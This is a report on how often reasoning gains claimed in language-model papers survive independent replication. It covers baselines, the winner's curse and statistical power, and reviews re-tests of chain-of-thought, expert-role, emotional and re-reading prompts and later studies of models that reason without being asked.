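# How often reported reasoning gains in language model papers survive independent replication

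## What a reported gain is and what it means for it to survive

Large language models are computer programs that write text one word or word fragment at a time. Since 2022, researchers have published many methods for making these models better at reasoning, which means solving problems that take several steps, such as competition mathematics or programming. Some methods change only the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. Others let the model answer many times and then choose among the answers, or train the model further. To show that a method works, researchers nearly always run the model with and without it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report how much the share of correct answers rises.

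When other researchers remeasure a reported gain, they often find a smaller one, and sometimes none. To say how often gains survive, we have to define what the gain is, what kind of check counts, and how much of the gain must remain. We also have to estimate how much shrinkage to expect, because gains tend to shrink a lot even when nobody has done anything wrong.

### How a paper gets its headline number

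In a typical case from 2025, a team takes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and trains it further on mathematics. To find out whether the training helped, the team tests the model on a benchmark, often AIME'24, the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination for US high-school students. The team puts each question in a prompt with instructions to show the steps and give a final answer. The model's output is partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The team therefore collects several answers per question. Software called an evaluation harness extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the official one. The share of correct answers across all attempts is the model's pass@1.

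The team then does the same for the baseline, here the model as it was before the extra training, and subtracts:

gain = accuracy with the method − accuracy of the baseline

Teams make different choices at each of these steps. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compiles the settings behind the published AIME'24 scores of about twenty open models. The number of answers per question ranged from 1 to 64, and the maximum answer length ranged from 3,000 tokens (word fragments) to more than 32,000. A model that reaches the limit before finishing its solution scores zero on that question.

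The prompt can matter even more. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares two common ways of posing the same multiple-choice science questions. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with one and 81.3% with the other, while an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, fell from 38.0% to 26.6%. A paper that tests its own method in one style and copies its baseline from a paper that used the other could therefore report a gain of more than 20 points even if the method improved nothing. Biderman and colleagues point out that copying is sometimes the only option. The developers of the first Llama models had to take the scores of two rival models from the rivals' own reports, because outsiders could not run those models.

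Papers also differ in whether they report gains in percentage points or as relative improvements. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a training method called Oat-Zero raised a small mathematics model's score from 11.3% to 16.0% on AIME'24, and from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The relative improvement is 42% in both cases, but the gains are 4.7 and 21.8 percentage points, or about 1.4 more questions answered correctly on AIME'24 and 109 more on MATH500. Because relative figures make gains from a low baseline look larger, this report gives gains in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

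### Reproduction, replication and reanalysis

A reproduction re-runs a paper's experiment, with or without the original code, to see whether it gives the reported number. A replication tests the same claim with new data, other models or a new implementation. A reanalysis checks the claim using only published numbers or released outputs.

Researchers define "reproducible" and "replicable" in different ways. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the NeurIPS conference's reproducibility programme, calls work reproducible when the same data and tools give the same result, and replicable when different data do. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) sets a stricter standard for replication, requiring a different team to write its own code. The distinction matters because re-running a released script may reproduce a number exactly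 without correcting a badly measured baseline.

The social sciences have recent figures for all three kinds of check. They come from SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers, and are summarised in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Of 143 papers, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. The nearest term to reanalysis in these fields is "robustness", which means trying other reasonable analyses on the same data. In a set of 100 papers, 74% of these independent reanalyses reached the original conclusion. Of 164 papers that researchers tested on new data, 49% replicated. These rates don't predict the rates for language model papers, but they show that a claim can pass one kind of check and fail another.

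### When a gain survives

The simplest measure of what is left after a re-test is a ratio:

retained gain = re-tested gain ÷ reported gain

Retained gain is the re-test gain divided by the reported gain, and shrinkage is one minus this fraction. If a paper reports a gain of 10 points and the gain is 4 in a re-test, the retained gain is 0.4 and the shrinkage is 0.6. The retained gain is negative if the method lowers performance in the re-test, and it is erratic when the reported gain is tiny.

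A ratio alone does not show whether the method works, because the re-test is itself uncertain. Researchers usually measure this uncertainty with the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured gain typically is from the true gain. By convention, a gain is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance about one time in twenty when the true gain is zero. The table applies three common criteria to possible re-tests of a reported 10-point gain.

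| Re-tested gain (points) | Standard error | Same direction? | Significant? | At least half the reported size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | 4 | yes | no | no |

A re-test that finds 4 points with a standard error of 1.5 leaves little doubt that the method does something and that the paper overstated it. Whether that counts as a success depends on the criterion. In this report, a gain survives if an independent re-test finds it in the same direction and distinguishable from zero, against a correctly measured baseline. The retained gain measures its size separately. By this definition the 4-point result survives. The 6-point result, though larger, does not, because its re-test was too imprecise to distinguish it from zero, so a gain can fail to survive without being wrong.

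A field's replication success rate can depend on the criterion used. SCORE's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), reported rates from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen criteria, although some of the spread arose because not every criterion could be applied to every paper. The lowest rate came from asking whether the original effect fell inside the replication's margin of error. The highest came from pooling the original evidence with the new, so the original result counted toward its own confirmation. The amount of shrinkage also depended on the scale. The median correlation fell by 58%, but the shared variance, the square of the correlation, fell by 82%.

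### Why honest gains shrink

Suppose a method truly adds 2 points, an experiment measures this gain with a standard error of 5 points, and a paper appears only if the measured gain is significant, which here means above 9.8 points (1.96 × 5). Suppose also that every experiment is honest and correct. Most experiments measure a gain somewhere near 2 points and are not published. About 6% measure a gain above 9.8 points by chance, and those become papers.

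For measurements that follow the normal bell curve, the average of the published gains is

average published gain = μ + σ × φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (c − μ) ÷ σ

where μ is the true gain, σ the standard error, c the threshold for publication, φ the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ the area to the left of it. With the numbers above, z is 1.56 and the average comes to 11.95. The published gains are about 12 points, six times the truth.

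If an independent team repeats one of the published experiments with the same precision, it will find a gain of 2 points on average, for a retained gain of about one sixth. Its result will be positive about 66% of the time, reach half of a reported 12 points about 21% of the time, and be significant about 6% of the time. The replication will almost certainly "fail" even though the method works and the original experiment contained no mistake.

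Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that results that pass a significance threshold overstate the size of the effect on average, whatever the true effect, and that the overstatement grows with the standard error and the threshold. Their proof covers significant results in either direction, which changes the example only slightly.

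Papers on language models seldom run a significance test, but a much weaker filter also inflates published gains. If teams published every gain above zero and no losses, the average published gain in the example would be 4.8 points, more than twice the true gain. Measuring more precisely reduces the inflation far more than loosening the filter does. With a standard error of 1 point instead of 5, the significance threshold drops to 1.96 points, about half of the experiments pass it, and the published gains average 2.8 points.

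The size of the problem therefore depends on statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects a real effect. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) introduced the exaggeration ratio, the factor by which significant results overstate the true effect on average. At 80% power, the conventional target, the ratio is a harmless 1.12, but it becomes a concern when power falls below 50%. The paper's main example was a claim that attractive parents are 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research on sex ratios suggested a true difference of at most 1 point. If it were 1 point, significant results from such a study would overstate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would point in the wrong direction.

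Low power was common in language research before reasoning papers existed. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they examined on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, had adequate power. On one test with 1,725 items, a new method needed a lead of about 1.6 points for 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 0.6. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for comparing models, notes that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions, and AIME'24 has 30. The standard error of 5 in the example is realistic for a test of that size, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's score varied across random seeds with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

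Selection also happens inside a single project, whenever someone tries several variants and keeps the one with the best score. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much this inflates scores. They let models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, kept a rewrite whenever it scored better on a small set of questions, and compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. The score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

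Leaderboards, which rank many models by score, have a milder form of the same bias. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks with 173 models on its leaderboard. It estimated that the top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

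A reader can correct for some of this in advance. Van Zwet and Cator show that if the true gains in a field have mean zero and standard deviation τ, the best guess for any one of them is the reported gain multiplied by τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²). When τ and σ are both 5 points, a reported gain of 10 points becomes an expected gain of 5. Nobody knows τ for reasoning methods with much confidence, so the size of the correction is a matter of judgement. Readers should still expect a retained gain below one, which is not by itself evidence of carelessness.

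### Re-tests before 2022

Earlier re-tests in machine learning ran into weak baselines as well as noise. In deep reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards by trial and error, a 2018 replication found that the random seed and the scale of the rewards greatly changed how large the improvements looked, according to *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*. In language modelling, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, gave the LSTM, a network design from 1997, the same careful automatic tuning as two newer designs whose inventors had reported beating it. On a standard text collection, the LSTM reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) of 58.3, against 62.2 and 59.7 for the newer designs. Melis and his colleagues suspected that this was partly because researchers,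 almost unavoidably, tune their own designs more thoroughly than the ones they compare them with. In metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that most methods performed about alike after proper tuning on the same network. One widely cited 2017 paper had used a stronger pretrained network than its competitors, which probably accounted for much of its gain.

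## Prompting gains of 2022 and 2023 and their re-tests in 2024

The first reasoning methods for large language models changed only the prompt. In 2022, two teams reported that models solve many more word problems when prompted to write out their steps. In 2023, other teams reported gains from giving the model an expert's role, adding an emotional appeal, or repeating the question. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, re-tested four of these five claims on newer models and found almost no gains. One headline figure was already inflated when it was published. The step-by-step gains were real and large on the models of 2022, and they disappeared mostly because the models and the test questions changed.

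### Writing out the steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved problems, usually eight, before each test question. The baseline examples gave only the final answers. The chain-of-thought examples also included a few sentences of reasoning, and the model then wrote similar reasoning for the new question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, Google's PaLM 540B solved 17.9% with the baseline prompt and 56.9% with the chain-of-thought prompt, a gain of 39.0 points.

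That was one of the largest gains in the paper. Across five large models and five arithmetic benchmarks, changes in score ranged from −4.9 to +43.4 points and averaged +10.5. Wei and colleagues also reported that the method lowered scores for most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It also lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score from 90.9% to 88.8% on one-step problems, and from 79.5% to 73.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

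"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports two checks on its gains. Lucky wording is an unlikely explanation, because three of the authors separately wrote the reasoning for the examples, and Google's LaMDA 137B scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with their versions, against 6.5% with the baseline prompt. The model scored 6.4% when the examples contained a row of dots in place of the reasoning, so longer output alone did not produce the gain.

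Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples from the prompt and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. With text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of word problems. The average gain over twelve tasks was 26.6 points. They reported no gains on the two commonsense benchmarks, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

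Part of that average came from a badly measured baseline. Kojima and colleagues added another phrase to the prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get the final answer in the right format. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the baseline scored 12.7% with the phrase they chose, although guessing would give about 50%. With the plainer phrase "The answer is", the baseline scored 54.3%, and the gain fell from 42.1 points to −2.0.

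For eleven of its twelve tasks, "Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" reports results with two answer phrases, one tailored to the task's answer format and the plainer "The answer is". With the plainer phrase, the average gain from "Let's think step by step" over those eleven tasks drops from 23.8 points to 15.6. The gains on arithmetic barely change, going from 30.3 points to 28.0 on GSM8K and from 61.0 to 56.6 on MultiArith.

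### Expert roles and repeated questions

*ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 write a description of a suitable expert for each instruction, such as a physicist specialising in atomic structure, and then answer in that role. GPT-4 compared 500 of these answers with ordinary ones and rated the expert answer better 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer better 23% of the time.

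This claim is about which answers GPT-4 preferred, and those may not be the more accurate ones. The expert answers averaged 138 words and the ordinary ones 108, so GPT-4 may have rewarded length or thoroughness. Xu, Yang and colleagues did not report how often either kind of answer was correct.

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added "Read the question again:" and a second copy of the question to the prompt. These language models process text from left to right, so they first read the details of a problem before reaching what it asks. When they read the second copy, they can relate each detail to the whole question. With text-davinci-003, the successor to the model in the step-by-step paper, the gains averaged 3.81 points on arithmetic, 2.51 on commonsense questions and 1.85 on symbolic puzzles. With GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT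 at the time, the average gain over all fourteen datasets was only about 0.5 points unless the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

### The 115% gain from emotional prompts

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to the end of a prompt. They called the method EmotionPrompt and tried eleven phrases on six models. The abstract reports relative improvements of 8.00% on Instruction Induction, a collection of 24 fairly simple tasks, and 115% on 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

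The table gives the scores behind these two figures, averaged over the six models. The starting prompts came from people or from APE, a program that generates prompts. Instruction Induction scores are accuracies. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is the score for guessing and 100 is a human expert's score.

| Tasks | Starting prompt | No phrase | Average of the phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
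| BIG-Bench | human-written | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench | APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |
| Instruction Induction, no examples | human-written | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, no examples | APE | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 |
| Instruction Induction, five examples | human-written | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| Instruction Induction, five examples | APE | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 |

The 115% matches the average of two relative gains for the best phrase, 17.3% with the human-written prompts and 212.6% with the APE prompts. The score with the APE prompts tripled, but its baseline was so low that it rose by only 5 points on a 100-point scale. It remained below the score for the human-written prompts without an emotional phrase.

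Choosing the best phrase by its test score tends to inflate its measured gain, an effect known as the winner's curse. If eleven phrases had no effect and their scores differed only by independent noise, the highest score would average about 1.6 standard deviations above the true score. Li and colleagues compared the best of eleven variants with a single original prompt, so the baseline had no such advantage. The most effective phrase also differed between Instruction Induction and BIG-Bench, so a user could not have known in advance which to pick.

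Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the gain using the average of the phrases and got 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% across all the benchmarks. The 2.58% is the increase in the sum of the three rows with human-written prompts, from 109.78 to 112.61. Including the three APE rows would make it 3.6%, or about 1.2 points per row.

Their recalculation therefore leaves out the one row where averaging does not remove the effect. With APE prompts on BIG-Bench, the average phrase still more than doubled the score, from 2.39 to 5.20, mainly because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An emotional phrase may help when the starting prompt is very poor, but that is a much narrower claim than the abstract's. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional prefixes usually change average accuracy only slightly, and that the size of the change depends on the task, the model and the emotion.

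### The 2024 replication

Vaugrante and colleagues tested six models in June 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. They chose 150 questions from each of five benchmarks and checked by hand that none contained errors, which they had found to be common. The benchmarks were CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, ScienceQA (school science), NumGLUE (arithmetic word problems) and a set of cognitive reflection tests (short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer).

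The researchers set the temperature to 0 and asked each model to write its final answer after a marker of four hash signs. The models could write anything before the marker. The researchers graded the answers using matching rules, GPT-4o and manual checks. For EmotionPrompt, they drew one of the phrases at random for each question, which avoids the selection problem in the original.

The table compares their results with the average gains in the original papers. The last column gives p, the probability of a difference at least as large if the prompt had no effect.

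| Prompt | Average gain in the original | Gain in the re-test | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 26.6 | 0 | .80 |
| ExpertPrompting | accuracy not reported | 1 | .21 |
| EmotionPrompt | 1.2 (average phrase) | 1 | .74 |
| Re-Reading, Llama 3 models | not tested on these models | positive on both | below .05 |
| Re-Reading, other four models | 2.7 (text-davinci-003) | at most 2 | .26 for the largest gain |

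The paper contains a few small mistakes. It calls the ExpertPrompting result a "significant improvement", although p = .21 is not significant, and the next sentence correctly treats the result as a failure to replicate. It reports Kojima and colleagues' average improvement as 35.93%, which is their average accuracy without the step-by-step prompt. It also criticises the Re-Reading paper for using only 112 tasks, but Xu, Tao and colleagues ran 112 experiments on datasets with about 14,000 questions in total. These mistakes don't affect the new measurements, but they make the original results look weaker, or further from the re-test, than they were.

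The re-test also did not address every claim directly. It used the step-by-step sentence without worked examples, so it did not test Wei and colleagues' method. It measured the accuracy of answers to expert prompts, which the inventors of those prompts had not claimed to measure. Its EmotionPrompt results agree well with the original data when results are averaged across phrases.

Of the four prompts, only Re-Reading shows a gain that survives in this study, and only on two of six models. The chi-squared statistics for the two Llama 3 models, 13.1 and 19.4, are unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for six models. With 750 questions per model, they imply gains of more than about 5 points, unless the models were already nearly perfect. Vaugrante and colleagues count GPT-3.5 as a failed replication because the original paper reported a gain on it. But that gain was only about half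 a point when the prompt did not request reasoning, so a re-test would be expected to find no significant gain.

### Why the step-by-step gain disappeared

A drop from 26.6 points to 0 is too large to be noise. One cause is the choice of questions. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain from chain-of-thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking the state of a flipped coin, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without.

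Because published results may overstate gains (see the previous section), Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. On 13 datasets that mainly test knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, only about 32% of the comparisons showed a significant gain after a strict correction for multiple tests, and nearly half of those gains were on MMLU and its harder successor.

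To find the reason, they also split each problem into making a plan, such as a short program, and carrying it out. A plan alone helped little. Most of the benefit came from carrying out the calculation in writing, and an ordinary program interpreter usually did that better than the model. Questions about everyday life rarely involve much calculation, so written steps have little to improve.

NumGLUE, the only one of the replication's five benchmarks devoted to arithmetic, had the largest gain from the step-by-step prompt, at 2.78 points (p = .18). The original paper had already reported no gain on two benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, so a null result on those two confirms the original finding.

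The other cause is that newer models write out their steps without being asked. The experiments on re-reading show this well because Xu, Tao and colleagues ran every dataset with and without "Let's think step by step". Six of their arithmetic datasets also appear in the original step-by-step paper. The table gives average accuracy on those six, weighting each dataset equally, with the original result in the first row.

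| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Gain | Gain on GSM8K alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (Kojima and colleagues) | 42.7 | 60.4 | 17.8 | 30.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 53.9 | 75.1 | 21.3 | 39.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8 | 81.8 | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.5 | 92.9 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The second row is in effect an independent replication, because the team used its own prompts and had no stake in the older method. The retained gain is 1.2, so the full arithmetic gain persists on the next model from the same developer. The gain disappears on GPT-3.5, which scores higher without the sentence than text-davinci-003 does with it.

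Xu, Tao and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 often wrote step-by-step solutions to these arithmetic problems under the plain prompt. It answered directly on Coin Flip, a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not flipped it, and the sentence still raised its accuracy from 52.0% to 88.8%. This difference doesn't fully explain the results, since GPT-3.5 also answered date puzzles directly and the sentence lowered its score on them from 47.4% to 43.6%.

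Vaugrante and colleagues suspected the same cause but were reluctant to rely on it. They pointed out that GPT-3.5 often gave short answers under their plain prompt and still did not gain significantly from the step-by-step prompt. That prompt lengthened GPT-4o's average response from 531 characters to 931 but hardly changed its accuracy. However, most of their questions did not involve the kind of calculation that written steps help with, and GPT-4o's shorter responses may already have contained the necessary steps.

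Sprague and colleagues avoid this problem by using a baseline that tells the model to answer immediately. Compared with that baseline, chain-of-thought raised the scores of 2024's models by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Written reasoning therefore still helped a great deal on mathematics in 2024, even though asking for it often added nothing. Later studies directly measured the effect of reasoning that models write without being asked.

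High baseline scores also limit how much a prompt can help. GPT-4o-mini answers 93.4% of GSM8K correctly without any special prompt, so no prompt could raise its score on that benchmark by more than 6.6 points or repeat the original 30-point gain. Vaugrante and colleagues recommend harder questions for this reason.

### What 150 questions can detect

The replication could easily have missed the smaller claimed gains, because it used only 150 questions per benchmark. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 3-70B gained 8.67 points from the step-by-step prompt, or 13 more correct answers, but the result was not significant (p = .14). At around 80% accuracy, the standard error of such a difference is about 4.6 points, so a gain has to exceed 9 points to be significant. For one model on all 750 questions, the threshold is about 4 points. For all six models together, it is about 1.7 points, or somewhat more in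 practice because the models answered the same questions.

These thresholds don't prevent detection of a 26.6-point gain, but they matter for Re-Reading, where the original gains were mostly 2 to 4 points. Claude 3 Opus gained 2 points, roughly as expected from the original paper, but 750 questions are too few to distinguish that gain from zero. The average gains of about 1 point for expert and emotional prompts are also compatible with both no effect and a true gain of 2 points, so neither gain survives replication.

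Small samples can also exaggerate harm. The step-by-step prompt had a significant effect in only one of thirty combinations of model and benchmark, a loss of 11.33 points for Llama 3-70B on StrategyQA. If the prompt had no effect, chance alone would produce one or two significant results among the thirty.

A paired test could have detected smaller effects in the same data. Each model answered the same questions with and without the special prompt, but the reported statistics match a test that treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. A paired test uses only the questions that the model got right under one prompt and wrong under the other. This removes much of the noise when most questions have the same result under both prompts, as is usually the case for a model with near-perfect scores.

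## Chain-of-thought gains on newer models and against a stricter baseline, 2025 to 2026

By 2024 the step-by-step prompt had mostly stopped raising scores, and researchers suspected that newer models write out their reasoning without being asked. Later studies measured how often models do this and how much of the gain it hides. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that chain-of-thought raised one commercial model's score by 2.7 points over the usual kind of baseline and by 16.0 points over a baseline that left no room for reasoning. Reasoning in steps still greatly improves such a model's score, even though asking for the steps adds little.

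### Small gains without built-in reasoning, none with it

In 2025 a team at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania began a series of "Prompting Science" reports. The first, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), showed that small changes to the prompt or the scoring can greatly change the same model's results. The second, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, repeated every question 25 times. According to the summary by Ariel and colleagues, chain-of-thought helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, and made a negligible difference to models designed to reason. Repetition reduces the noise from random variation in a model's answers: if a model has an even chance of getting a question right, the standard error of its score on that question falls from 50 points with one attempt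 to 10 with 25. The Wharton team tested only one wording of the chain-of-thought prompt, however, and repetition does not reduce the uncertainty this creates.

In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared more prompts under one protocol at IBM. They used ten multiple-choice benchmarks, collected one answer per question at temperature 0, and extracted all answers the same way. For the baseline, they prompted models to give only the letter of the answer. The average score was 48.3% across eight models run without a reasoning mode and 70.8% across four models that reason before they answer. The table gives the gains over those scores.

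| Prompt | Gain without a reasoning mode | Gain with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Invent and solve similar problems first | 4.69 | −0.37 |
| Make a plan, then solve | 4.61 | −0.51 |
| Think step by step | 4.41 | −0.14 |
| Think step by step as a reliability engineer | 4.25 | −0.50 |
| Think step by step, inductively | 3.92 | −0.17 |
| Question repeated | −1.15 | −0.39 |
| Write a background document first | −1.09 | −2.95 |

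All five prompts that ask for reasoning helped the models without a reasoning mode (p < 0.000001 for each), and the five did not differ significantly from one another. The chain-of-thought gain therefore persists on these models, although it is much smaller than the 26.6 points Kojima and colleagues reported on a different mix of tasks. None of the prompts helped the models that were already reasoning.

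The expert role added nothing to the plain step-by-step prompt. This was a weak test of expert roles, because the assigned role was a reliability engineer even on medical questions. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) used 38 different roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found only small overall differences in quality. The roles made answers look more expert and better structured, but less readable and direct. That fits the original ExpertPrompting result, which measured GPT-4's preferences, not accuracy.

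Repeating the question also failed to help, although *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) had reported 47 wins and no losses in 70 tests with reasoning off. Preet and colleagues describe their 1.15-point loss as not significant, but they report p = .017, which is significant by the usual convention. The two studies don't directly conflict because Leviathan's team tested Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models, while the IBM team tested Llama, Mistral and Granite models.

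The choice of which answer to score affected measured accuracy more than any of the prompts did. The prompt that asks for similar problems leads models to write several answers in the required format, and only the last one responds to the real question. Preet and colleagues scored the last answer and found a gain of 4.7 points with this prompt. Scoring the first answer would have put accuracy at 22.5% and turned that gain into a loss of 25.8 points.

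*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a similar split between models with reasoning on and off. The experiments measured how accuracy on MATH-500 changed after adding a cue, a short string of tokens that tends to set off reasoning. The gain depended on what the model did without the cue. With the reasoning mode off, the cue raised the scores of two Qwen3 models by 6 and 7 points and roughly doubled the length of their responses. With the mode on, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. A version of Olmo-3-32B trained with reinforcement learning gained nothing from a cue under the prompt format used in its training, but gained 38 points under a different format.

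### Models that reason when told not to

A model may still answer step by step when its reasoning mode is switched off. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes this to the many step-by-step solutions in training data, from which instruction-following models learn to produce such solutions unprompted.

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how persistently models write out reasoning. They gave six models yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended mathematics problems, with the reasoning mode off or at its lowest setting. In one condition they added the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." In another, they wrote the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. GPT-5.5 classified each response by whether it contained a reasoning step, and its labels matched those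 of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

The table gives the share of responses with visible reasoning for all the models. The accuracies are averages over the four models tested in every condition.

| Questions | Visible reasoning, mode off | Visible reasoning, told to answer directly | Accuracy, mode off | Accuracy, told to answer directly | Accuracy, answer begun for the model |
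|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

On mathematics, nearly every response contained reasoning even with the reasoning mode off, and most still did when the models were explicitly told to leave it out. Question difficulty does not fully explain how often reasoning appears. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the same multiple-choice problems as yes-or-no questions, the share of Qwen3-32B's responses with visible reasoning fell from 87% to 37%, while its accuracy barely changed.

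The drop from 83.8% to 32.8% probably overstates how much the reasoning helped. On yes-or-no questions, the instruction removed almost all visible reasoning without reducing accuracy, but beginning the answer for the model reduced accuracy by 9 points. Some of that loss must come from the procedure itself. Models sometimes left the answer box empty or unclosed, or corrected themselves later in the response, and the researchers scored only the first answer.

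These results may also explain why, in the IBM study, turning on the reasoning mode raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.7 points but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.1. With the mode off, Claude may already have been doing more of its reasoning in the ordinary answer. Preet and colleagues confirmed that neither model spent any reasoning tokens with the mode off, but that count covers only the separate reasoning channel, and they did not check the answers themselves for reasoning.

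### Requested and forced baselines

If a model also reasons in its "direct" answer, subtracting that answer's accuracy removes part of the chain-of-thought gain. Ariel and colleagues therefore compared two ways of getting a direct answer:

- For the requested baseline, they asked the model to give only the final answer, without any working. The model could still write as much as it liked.
- For the forced baseline, they sent the same request but also wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply. The model could then add at most 16 tokens, which is enough for a number but not for a solution.

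One example is a problem about dividing 10 by a fraction. A Qwen3 model wrote 84 tokens, including its working, when asked for only the answer. It wrote 12 tokens when forced to answer and 218 with the step-by-step prompt.

The main experiment used 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Each model answered every question in all three conditions under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates that varied in wording and formatting. The three main benchmarks were GSM8K, the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. A fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, has questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The researchers held it back until they had finished all other analyses. They also tested six larger models and Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's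 commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off.

A requested answer counted as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, and w is a model's share of long answers. On average, w was 43% on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, but individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. A judge model found a reasoning step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, and in at most 1% of the short answers.

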